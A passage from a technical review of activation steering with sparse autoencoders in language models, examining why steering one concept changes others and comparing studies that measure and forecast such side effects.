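Across four ranking methods, three tasks and two models, this raised the success rate in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points, with a median of about 1.2. The text stayed about as fluent. In a separate test on toxicity, one method succeeded 65.6% of the time with the core features alone, 67.0% when randomly chosen features filled the remaining places, and 70.2% when the neighbours filled them. Using ten times as many top-ranked features worked less well than adding the neighbours. Similarity therefore seems to identify useful features that the ranking misses, which is what we would expect if a concept had split across several features.

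However, the neighbours were not always related to the concept. A feature for different perspectives in relationships had a neighbour for programming errors, with a cosine of 0.44. The neighbour labelled "profanity and strong negative emotions" had a cosine of only 0.20 with the feature for anger, although the two are clearly related. Either some labels are wrong, or similar directions can stand for different concepts. If similar directions can stand for different concepts, adding neighbours could introduce new side effects, and Liu and colleagues did not measure changes in unrelated concepts. Their gains support the prediction that splitting weakens steering, but they don't show that combining features makes steering more selective.

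### Training on differences between texts

Sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) learn from the difference between two texts' activations. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* uses the example of a "pretty pink round matte frame" and an "ugly grey round metallic frame". Each phrase has five concepts, but only three differ, so the difference is simpler to describe than either phrase.

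The main result is a proof that, under certain assumptions, each decoder direction of an SSAE moves exactly one concept. In technical terms, the concepts are identified up to permutation and scaling, so only their order, sign and size remain unknown. The proof assumes that:

- Activations are a linear function of the concepts, $x = Ac$.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can be no more of them than dimensions.
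- The differences between texts span the space of varying concepts, so any change in those concepts is a weighted sum of changes that occur in the pairs.
- No concept always changes together with another, and the sizes of the changes vary continuously.

The first three assumptions let an SSAE recover the concepts up to a mixing matrix, even without a sparsity constraint. The constraint rules out mixing, because mixing makes the changes less sparse. Suppose half the pairs differ only in tense, a change of $(1, 0)$, and half only in sentiment, a change of $(0, 1)$. Each change has one non-zero entry, so the average is 1. If the SSAE added half of every sentiment change to its tense entry, $(0, 1)$ would become $(0.5, 1)$ and the average would rise to 1.5. An SSAE limited to an average of 1 could not use that solution.

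The theory also requires the right number of features and the right sparsity limit, neither of which is known for ordinary text. In practice, the researchers use as many features as the activation has dimensions, and they limit the total size of the entries instead of their number. The four-concept experiment also breaks the assumption of continuous change, since a sentence is in either the past or the present tense. The guarantee therefore does not strictly apply to this experiment, so the SSAEs' average selectivity of 0.29 to 0.50 does not contradict the proof.

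In the original experiments on Gemma-2-2B, the SSAE's benefit was clearest when two concepts were correlated. On a small dataset with correlated concepts, the mean correlation coefficient was 0.90 for the SSAE, 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.58 for a public SAE. On a dataset about refusing requests, the SSAE scored 0.62, barely above the public SAE's 0.61 and well below the probe's 0.90.

To measure steering, the researchers compared each decoder direction with the difference between two texts that differ in one concept. SSAE directions generally matched better, which suggests they contain less of other concepts. However, when the SSAE had more features than there were varying concepts, this steering score rose while the correlation score fell. Good steering therefore doesn't seem to depend on recovering each concept in a single feature.

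### Which mismatch fits the four concepts?

There is good evidence that features and concepts do not match one to one. If they did, changing one aspect of a text's meaning should change a few corresponding active features. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) found this correspondence on synthetic inputs in a toy model, but not in natural text with controlled changes.

The high disentanglement and low completeness in the four-concept experiment fit well with the idea that each concept is split across several features. But Mueller and colleagues expected this pattern to make steering leave the target concept unchanged, not change unrelated concepts, so splitting into clean features cannot explain the side effects on those concepts.

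Features that represent combinations of concepts would explain the low selectivity, and so would hedging. Both should also lower the disentanglement score, because the activations of mixed features help predict more than one concept. But that score may be too high in wide SAEs, so it doesn't rule out either explanation. Hedging also requires correlated concepts and a narrow SAE, but selectivity was low even when the concepts were almost uncorrelated and the SAEs had thousands of features for a simple set of sentences.

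Decoder directions can also mix concepts without lowering the disentanglement score. Suppose features A and B both have activation 1 in every past-tense sentence and 0 otherwise. A's direction is 0.5 along "past" and 0.4 along "positive", while B's is 0.5 along "past" and −0.4 along "positive". When both are active, their sentiment components cancel and only the past-tense component remains. Both activations predict tense and neither predicts sentiment, so disentanglement is perfect and completeness is low. But increasing A's activation alone by 4 units moves tense by 2 and sentiment by 1.6.

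A penalty on the size of activations discourages this arrangement, because the two directions have a combined length of 1.28, while one clean feature would need only 1. A Top-K SAE has no such penalty, although the pair would take up two of its *K* places. It's unclear whether trained SAEs contain many such pairs. Comparing each top feature's decoder direction with the probe directions for the other concepts could test this, but Mueller and colleagues do not report it.

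The SSAEs come closest to providing it. If Mueller and colleagues steered them at the last layer, where the probes are, clamping feature $i$ from $f_i$ to $c$ changes the logit for value $j$ by

$$(c - f_i)\, w_j \cdot d_i$$

where $w_j$ is the probe's weight vector and $d_i$ the decoder direction. The SSAEs' side effects would then have to come from overlap between the decoder directions and the probes for other concepts. For the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, half of the network lies between the feature and the probe, so even a clean direction could produce side effects further on.

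## Does the rest of the model spread the effect to other concepts?

Steering with a feature that matched its concept exactly could still affect other concepts, because later layers process the changed activations. In the four-concept experiment, the layers between the ReLU and Top-K SAEs and the probes could have turned a change in tense into a change in sentiment. If later layers often do this, a better SAE would not be enough to make steering selective.

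### How one push becomes several changes

Let $h$ be the residual stream at the steered layer and $F(h)$ the stream at the last layer, where a probe for concept value $k$ computes the logit $\Pi_k = w_k \cdot F(h) + b_k$. If we add $\alpha d_i$ to $h$, the last layer changes by approximately $\alpha J d_i$, where the matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every coordinate of $F(h)$ with respect to every coordinate of $h$. The logit then changes by

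$$\Delta \Pi_k \approx \alpha\, w_k \cdot (J d_i) = \alpha\, g_k \cdot d_i, \qquad g_k = J^{\top} w_k$$

The vector $g_k$ measures how sensitive concept $k$'s logit is to the steered layer, and it points in the direction in which a small push raises that logit fastest. Under this approximation, feature $i$ has no side effect on concept $k$ only if $d_i$ is perpendicular to $g_k$. Feature $i$ can still affect concept $k$ when $d_i$ is perpendicular to the decoder direction of concept $k$'s own feature. Duan uses the same approximation to describe how steering one feature changes the features of a later SAE.

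Each layer adds its output to the stream, so $J = I + A$, where $I$ carries the push forward unchanged and $A$ is the response of the later layers:

$$\Delta \Pi_k \approx \alpha\, w_k \cdot d_i + \alpha\, w_k \cdot (A d_i)$$

The first term is the overlap between the decoder direction and the probe, which would exist even if steering had no effect on the later layers. The second term is how much the later layers spread the effect to other concepts.

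For example, suppose the steered layer has one coordinate for tense, $t$, and one for sentiment, $s$, and each concept's feature points exactly along its coordinate. Suppose the later layers then turn $(t, s)$ into $(t - 0.3s,\; s + 0.5t)$.

| Push at the steered layer | Final change in tense | Final change in sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tense feature, (2, 0) | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Sentiment feature, (0, 2) | −0.6 | 2.0 |
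| Both, (2, 2) | 1.4 | 3.0 |
| Tilted direction, (2, −1) | 2.3 | 0.0 |

The two features are perpendicular, yet each changes the other's concept. Their effects add up exactly, so the later layers can spread a feature's effect to other concepts and still produce additive effects like those in the four-concept experiment. An interaction between features $i$ and $j$ would first appear in the second-order term $\alpha_i \alpha_j\, d_i^{\top} H_k d_j$, where $H_k$ holds the second derivatives of the logit. The near-perfect additivity in the experiment suggests that this term was small.

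The last row shows that a direction can be selective without being any feature's decoder direction. At the steered layer, $(2, -1)$ looks like a mixture of past tense and negative sentiment, but its sentiment component cancels the sentiment that the later layers add.

### What an accurate probe should ignore

The example treats the final coordinates as direct measures of tense and sentiment, but Mueller and colleagues used trained probes, which limits what spread can explain. Suppose past-tense sentences differ from present-tense ones by a vector $a$ at the steered layer. If the later layers were linear, the sentences would differ by $Ja$ at the last layer. A sentiment probe trained on sentences in which the two concepts are unrelated learns weights $w$ with $w \cdot Ja = 0$. Steering along $a$ would then leave the probe's logit unchanged, however much the later layers mixed the two coordinates.

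Linear spread can therefore mislead an accurate probe only if the decoder direction differs from $a$. This is quite likely, because about ten features share each concept in most of these SAEs, and $a$ is the sum of the changes in all of them. If $a$ were $(1, -0.5)$ in the example, one feature might supply the $(1, 0)$ part and other features the rest. Turning up that feature alone would leave out the part that normally keeps sentiment steady. Each of these features could track only tense, so the problem would not show up in the disentanglement score, as with two decoder directions whose sentiment components cancel.

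The other possibility is that the later layers respond nonlinearly to steering at five times a feature's maximum activation.

Two results from the four-concept experiment suggest that spread through later layers isn't the whole explanation. The sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs) also had side effects, and if Mueller and colleagues steered at the last layer, there were no later layers to spread the effect. On Pythia, the Top-K features were much more selective than the ReLU features even though the same later layers processed both, so the pushes themselves must have differed in some important way.

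### Do later layers redirect a push?

One way to test for spread is to remove the overlap between two steering directions and see whether the side effect disappears. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) does this with vectors $v$ and $u$ for two behaviours, subtracting from $v$ its projection onto $u$ at every layer:

$$\tilde v = v - \frac{v \cdot u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}\, u$$

The new vector, which is perpendicular to $u$, still produced the intended behaviour, but it also produced the other behaviour at rates of up to 60%, 70% and 80% in the three cases. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) likewise found that making steering vectors perpendicular did not eliminate interference.

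The first-order account predicts this, because a side effect depends on the other behaviour's sensitivity $g$, not on its steering vector $u$. In the example above, $(1, 0)$ raises sentiment even though it is already perpendicular to $(0, 1)$. But the side effect would also persist if $u$ were a poor estimate of the second behaviour's direction.

Later layers can also cancel the effect of steering. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) steered how Llama 3.1 8B rated the emotions in short stories. Steering with a probe's weight vector at one layer was ineffective because later layers counteracted it, so the researchers had to steer seven layers at once. In the formula, $w \cdot (Ad)$ was negative and offset $w \cdot d$. Difference-of-means directions worked from a single layer. They also affected unintended concepts less than the probe directions did, though their largest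 effect on the target was smaller too.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) examined steering vectors trained to improve a model's reasoning and found that vectors at different layers improved performance by similar amounts. But the shift that an early vector caused at a later layer was nearly perpendicular to the vector trained for that later layer. The study concludes that steering works through different mechanisms at different layers, so the result is not direct evidence that the network rotates one fixed signal.

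Later layers can respond to steering in an orderly way. In *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), steering at layer 16 changed the distribution of SAE activations at layers 20 to 31 smoothly as the coefficient varied. The coefficient that brought the activations closest to those of a target dataset was also similar at each of these layers. These results support using a simple approximation at moderate steering strengths, although a smooth average could hide irregular changes in individual concepts.

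*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes measuring how much the layers after layer $\ell$ amplify small random pushes:

$$\lambda(\ell) = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert F(h_\ell + \alpha \epsilon_k) - F(h_\ell) \rVert}{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.01\, \lVert h_\ell \rVert$$

Here $\epsilon_k$ is a random direction. A high $\lambda$ suggests that steering at that layer may be unpredictable, but it doesn't identify which concepts will change. The study also found that none of its five families of concepts in Gemma-2-2B aligned with the model's output at layers 0 to 15. The alignment appeared abruptly between layers 18 and 24, although a nonlinear probe could detect some concepts much earlier. Mueller and colleagues steered this model at layer 13, so a concept probably still needed much processing by later layers before it could affect the output.

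### Side effects without an SAE

If SAEs were the main source of side effects, steering directions made without them should be much more selective. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects for 67 chat assistant behaviours, such as thoroughness, empathy and refusal strictness. They made a difference-of-means direction for each behaviour by contrasting prompts that express it with prompts that suppress it.

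For every direction, they found the range of coefficients over which the text stayed fluent, then steered at five strengths within it on 96 prompts. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, scored each answer from 1 to 4 on every behaviour. They measured the size of each side effect as the slope of the score against the coefficient, multiplied by the width of the range. Each model required about 128,000 answers.

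| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours that could be steered | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Pairs with a significant side effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
| Median size of those side effects (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Variation in size explained by the affected behaviour | 45% | 34% | 49% |
| Variation in size explained by the steered behaviour | 8% | 15% | 5% |

Steering one behaviour changed between 22 and 33 others on average. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards initiative changed 36 other behaviours, while steering towards detecting harmful intent changed only nine. The largest effects exceeded one point.

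Steering in random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. This control used only six cells and one random seed, but it suggests that the side effects depend on the direction of steering, not only on its strength. Excessive steering is also unlikely to explain most of the side effects, because the researchers excluded strengths that damaged the text.

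In the last two rows of the table, the size of a side effect depended much more on which behaviour it affected than on which one the researchers steered. Some behaviours seem to change easily under any intervention, so they might change even if researchers choose the steering direction carefully.

Many of the effects were also asymmetric. Among pairs in which each behaviour significantly affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The cosine between two directions is the same in both orders, so it cannot predict this asymmetry. The first-order formula can, because $g_j \cdot d_i$ and $g_i \cdot d_j$ are different quantities. The tense and sentiment features in the earlier example have this property.

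Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects for behaviours left out of the fit, and its best variant explained 23%. For Gemma-3-12B, plain cosine similarity explained only about 1%. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that steering with one will not affect the behaviour the other targets.

### Are the behaviours related in meaning?

Some of these side effects are easy to understand. A model that takes more initiative will probably give more examples, and one that uses more analogies may become easier for a novice to follow. One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in side effects in each model. It ranged from short, punchy answers to initiative, examples and step-by-step guidance. Many side effects that seem separate may therefore be part of a single change in how much the model elaborates.

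Ong and colleagues checked whether their scoring had created this pattern. On unsteered answers, the strongest pattern in the scores accounted for only 9% to 10% of the variation, so the judge did not simply give all these behaviours similar scores. Differences in answer length explained 11% to 19% of the side effects. Pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary answers were no more common among the side effects than among all pairs. About half of the significant effects consisted mostly of something other than the main pattern.

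These checks make it unlikely that the scoring rules produced the side effects, but the behaviours could still be related in the model. Bigelow and colleagues found that steering towards sadness raised ratings of anger and lowered ratings of happiness. The closer two concepts were in a map of the model's ratings, the more steering one changed the other, with a correlation of 0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres. However, a set of arbitrary concepts with no such structure had weaker intended effects and larger side effects, so relatedness can't explain all the side effects.

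Training data can strengthen links between concepts. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* plots examples by warmth and sycophancy and finds almost none that are warm without being sycophantic. A direction learned from those examples can hardly separate the two traits.

Tense and sentiment have no comparable connection. We therefore can't use the coupling rate of 33% to 50% among assistant behaviours to estimate how often steering one concept would change another when the two are as unrelated as those in the four-concept experiment.

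### What this implies about blaming SAEs

Ong and colleagues show that side effects can be common without an SAE, so SAE training cannot be their only cause. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) supports this conclusion with a comparison of several steering methods on two Gemma 2 chat models, using eleven measures of side effects. Total damage generally grew as the intended concept became stronger, and no steering method consistently had a better trade-off than prompting. Some weak interventions slightly improved off-target scores.

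But a direction made without an SAE may represent more than one concept. Prompts that ask for thoroughness probably also produce longer answers with more examples, and the difference-of-means vector includes all of these changes. Its side effects could come from that mixture, from the later layers, or from both.

There is also evidence that SAEs can increase the spread to other concepts. When Chaudhary and Geiger edited a city's country in GPT-2 Small, a learned set of directions left the continent unchanged far more often than the best SAE's features did, even though the later layers were the same in both cases. A fair comparison for the four concepts would require steering the same model with SAE features and with supervised directions, at strengths that change the target equally.

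### Forecasting side effects from the path through the model

The first-order formula can also be used for prediction. Ong and colleagues fitted a linear map $W$ from activations at the steered layer to activations four or five layers later, using 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model. They trained a probe $r_j$ at the later layer for each behaviour and predicted the effect of direction $v_i$ on it as

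$$\hat M_{ij} = (W v_i) \cdot r_j$$

This is the earlier formula with an average, $W$, in place of $J$. The table shows the rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects for held-out steered behaviours. It includes only affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably.

| Prediction from | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between steering directions | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
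| Probe without the map, $v_i \cdot r_j$ | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Probe with the map, $(W v_i) \cdot r_j$ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Ceiling set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

The map improved the correlation by 0.06 to 0.10 (the difference between the second and third rows), so following the push through a few layers helps modestly. When the researchers included all 67 behaviours, the map no longer helped on Gemma-3-12B.

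For the largest predicted side effects, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The cosine was correct 66% to 75% of the time on its own largest predictions, too close to the new method to tell them apart with these data. The map's main advantages are therefore in ranking the side effects and covering behaviours that have no working steering direction.

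Most of the remaining error came from the probes. Even when Ong and colleagues gave the probes the real change in activations after steering, the correlations were only 0.33 to 0.45. When they instead fitted the readout to the measured effects of other steering directions, the correlations rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. The activations therefore contained information about the side effects that probes trained on ordinary text missed. This adds to doubts that such probes can read steered activations accurately, although here they also had to predict a judge's scores for whole answers from activations several layers and many tokens earlier.

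### Can the geometry of SAE features predict spread?

Duan looked for warning signs in SAE features themselves, using his scores for stability (how consistently a feature changes the output across contexts) and collateral spread (how many later features it disturbs relative to its effect on the output). He steered with a coefficient of 1.

The first-order formula suggests that a decoder direction that overlaps with many later features' sensitivities should disturb many of those features. Duan did not calculate the sensitivities and used statistics that take less computation. One is decoder crowding, the average absolute cosine between a feature's decoder direction and those of its nearest neighbours. Another is the direct-logit footprint, the size of the change the decoder direction would make to the output scores if it skipped all the later layers.

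The best predictor depended on the model. In GPT-2 Small, decoder crowding had the strongest correlation with the number of disturbed features, at 0.47. The direct-logit footprint was the best predictor in Pythia-70M, at 0.39, and in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.46. In Gemma-2-2B, the strongest correlation was between the length of a feature's encoder vector and the stability of its effects, at 0.35.

Differences in steering strength confound these correlations as evidence of spread, because stronger steering disturbs more features. Duan's method does not rescale the decoder directions to the same length, and in Llama their length correlated at 0.73 with the size of the effect. The direct-logit footprint also ignores the later layers by definition, so its success provides little evidence about what those layers do.

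Duan also ran a stricter test that used the predictions to choose features. He trained a predictor on some of the features and used it to rank the others. He then tested the features on new text, comparing those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy. He chose the groups to have similar predicted effect sizes. The table shows the main comparison for each model.

| Model | Stability: clean / messy | Collateral: clean / messy | Significant improvement |
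|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.61 / 0.54 | 3.49 / 4.01 | Both |
| Pythia-70M | 0.88 / 0.80 | 0.68 / 0.71 | Stability |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.17 / 0.21 | 0.43 / 0.45 | Collateral |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.22 / 0.21 | 0.21 / 0.28 | Collateral |

Choosing features by their predicted side effects helped most clearly in Llama, where the chosen features disturbed about a quarter fewer later features for the same effect on the output. In Gemma the reduction was only 4%, and a small difference in effect size could explain part of it. When Duan replaced the Llama SAEs with ones four times as wide, he could still predict side effects, but choosing features by those predictions helped less reliably. His method may be useful for ruling out poor candidates in a particular SAE, but it has not produced a general rule.

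The stability scores were only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, so the same feature pushed the next-token scores in very different directions from one context to another.

*Look Before You Steer* found that crowding can also make it easier to steer refusals. More crowded features tended to need smaller coefficients, with a correlation as strong as −0.55 in Gemma-2-9B. The relationship was weaker in Llama, and in Qwen3-8B it disappeared among the features that could be steered at all. The neighbours of easily steered features were 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as the neighbours of features that were hard to steer. They seem to help because they promote the same behaviour. Neighbours that represent something else could cause side effects in the same way, but the study measured only refusals.

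### The same feature has different effects in different contexts

The feature removals by Hoang and colleagues show how much the context matters. Removing feature $j$ when its activation is $z_j$ changes the decoder's output by exactly $-z_j d_j$, which always has the same direction. Any variation in the direction of the effect on the model's output must therefore come from the later layers and the context they process.

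For each feature, they compared the changes in the output scores across up to 64 contexts. If $v^{(1)}, \dots, v^{(n)}$ are the changes, scaled to length one, their average agreement is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v^{(a)} \cdot v^{(b)}$$

A value near 1 means removing the feature always has the same kind of effect. A low value can mean either that the effects vary within a few dimensions or that they have no simple pattern, so Hoang and colleagues used further tests to tell these cases apart.

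In three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, 10,632 features for a city's country were active in enough contexts to test. Only 25 of them had a single consistent direction of effect. Between 14% and 36%, depending on the SAE, had effects that varied within a few dimensions. Of 239 features consistently active during copying, rule-following or translation tasks, only three had a single direction of effect.

The inconsistent features still mattered. In a task where the model had to learn which words go with which label, removing nine features of the Top-K SAE together cut accuracy from 100% to 18%. Removing nine similarly active features chosen at random left accuracy at 94% on average.

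Removing a feature involves no unusually strong push, so the result shows that effects vary with context even at natural activation levels. In the first-order formula, $J$ depends on $h$ and the rest of the prompt, so the same $d_i$ can have different effects in different sentences. This is consistent with the additivity that Mueller and colleagues found, because the effects of two features can still add up within each sentence.

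However, Hoang and colleagues' findings don't show how often a feature changes an unrelated concept, because a feature can be consistent without being selective. For example, a feature that always raised both past tense and positive sentiment by the same amounts would be consistent but unselective. A feature that changed only tense could also look inconsistent in its effects on the output scores, since it might make "walked" more likely in one sentence and "sang" in another. Hoang and colleagues also tested only one layer of one model, and their method could not classify the effects of many features.

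### Building a steering vector from its effects

If the later layers transform a push, it makes sense to choose the push by its results. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, developed an early method for this, called SAE-Targeted Steering. It uses the SAE to measure the effects of steering:

1. Add a steering vector to the residual stream at layer 12 and let the model write many short texts.
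2. Run those texts through the model again and record the average SAE activations.
3. Subtract the averages for texts that the model wrote without steering.

In Gemma-2-2B, the effects of steering sometimes differed from the feature's label. One feature was active on the name of a month after a day, as in "1st of January", but steering with it made the model write the digits of years. Steering with a feature for the word "say" increased a feature for "hello". Chalnev and colleagues picked these examples because they were striking, but the examples show how a feature can promote what usually comes next instead of what it detects.

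The researchers measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear model to them. It predicts the effects $\hat y$ of a steering vector $x$ as $\hat y = xM + b$. Column $M_j$ of the matrix is an estimate of how sensitive feature $j$ is to a push in each direction, much like $g_j$ in the first-order formula, but averaged over contexts and over the text that follows. The steering vector for feature $j$ is

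$$s = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j \rVert} - \frac{M b}{\lVert M b \rVert}$$

The first term gives the largest predicted increase in feature $j$ for a push of fixed length. The second term subtracts a direction linked to changes that steering tends to cause regardless of its target.

Chalnev and colleagues tested the method on nine topics and behaviours, such as London, weddings and anger. A language model scored each text on how well it matched the target and how coherent it was, and the researchers multiplied the two scores. The table gives the average product over the nine tasks at the best strength for each.

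| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| SAE decoder direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Difference-of-means direction | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On the smaller model, the largest gain was for London, from 0.01 with the decoder direction to 0.54 with the new method. On the larger model, difference-of-means directions were better on four of the nine tasks. Still, the average gains are good evidence that a feature's decoder direction is often not the best one for producing its concept.

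These results are weaker evidence that the method reduces side effects on other concepts. Choosing $M_j$ maximises the effect on the target but ignores the predicted effects on all the other features. Chalnev and colleagues tried to account for those effects by using the pseudoinverse of $M$ to solve for a vector that raises feature $j$ and leaves the rest unchanged. On Gemma-2-2B, the average score fell to 0.12, slightly below that of the plain decoder direction.

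One reason may be that no vector can control all the features separately, because the SAE has 16,384 features and the residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. Errors in the estimated matrix also make the solution worse. Holding only a few chosen concepts steady, as in the example with tense and sentiment, would be much easier.

The targeted vectors probably avoid some general damage because the researchers scaled each of the 50,000 vectors used to collect the data until it raised the model's prediction loss by 0.5. A direction that disrupted many things reached that limit at a small coefficient, so its measured effect on any one feature was small. The fitted matrix therefore favours directions that change the target without disrupting the text. But the scores measure only the target and coherence, so a change in tense or sentiment would not lower them if the text stayed fluent. At very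 high strengths, the London vector made the model write almost entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London.

A later paper, *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026), brings downstream effects into training by teaching features to predict which features will be active at the next layer. An ordinary SAE only has to reconstruct its own layer. The paper compares steering methods at strengths that change the output distribution equally, so that some features aren't steered harder than others. It also evaluates steering separately from how well the features reconstruct the path between layers, since features that are good at one may be poor at the other.
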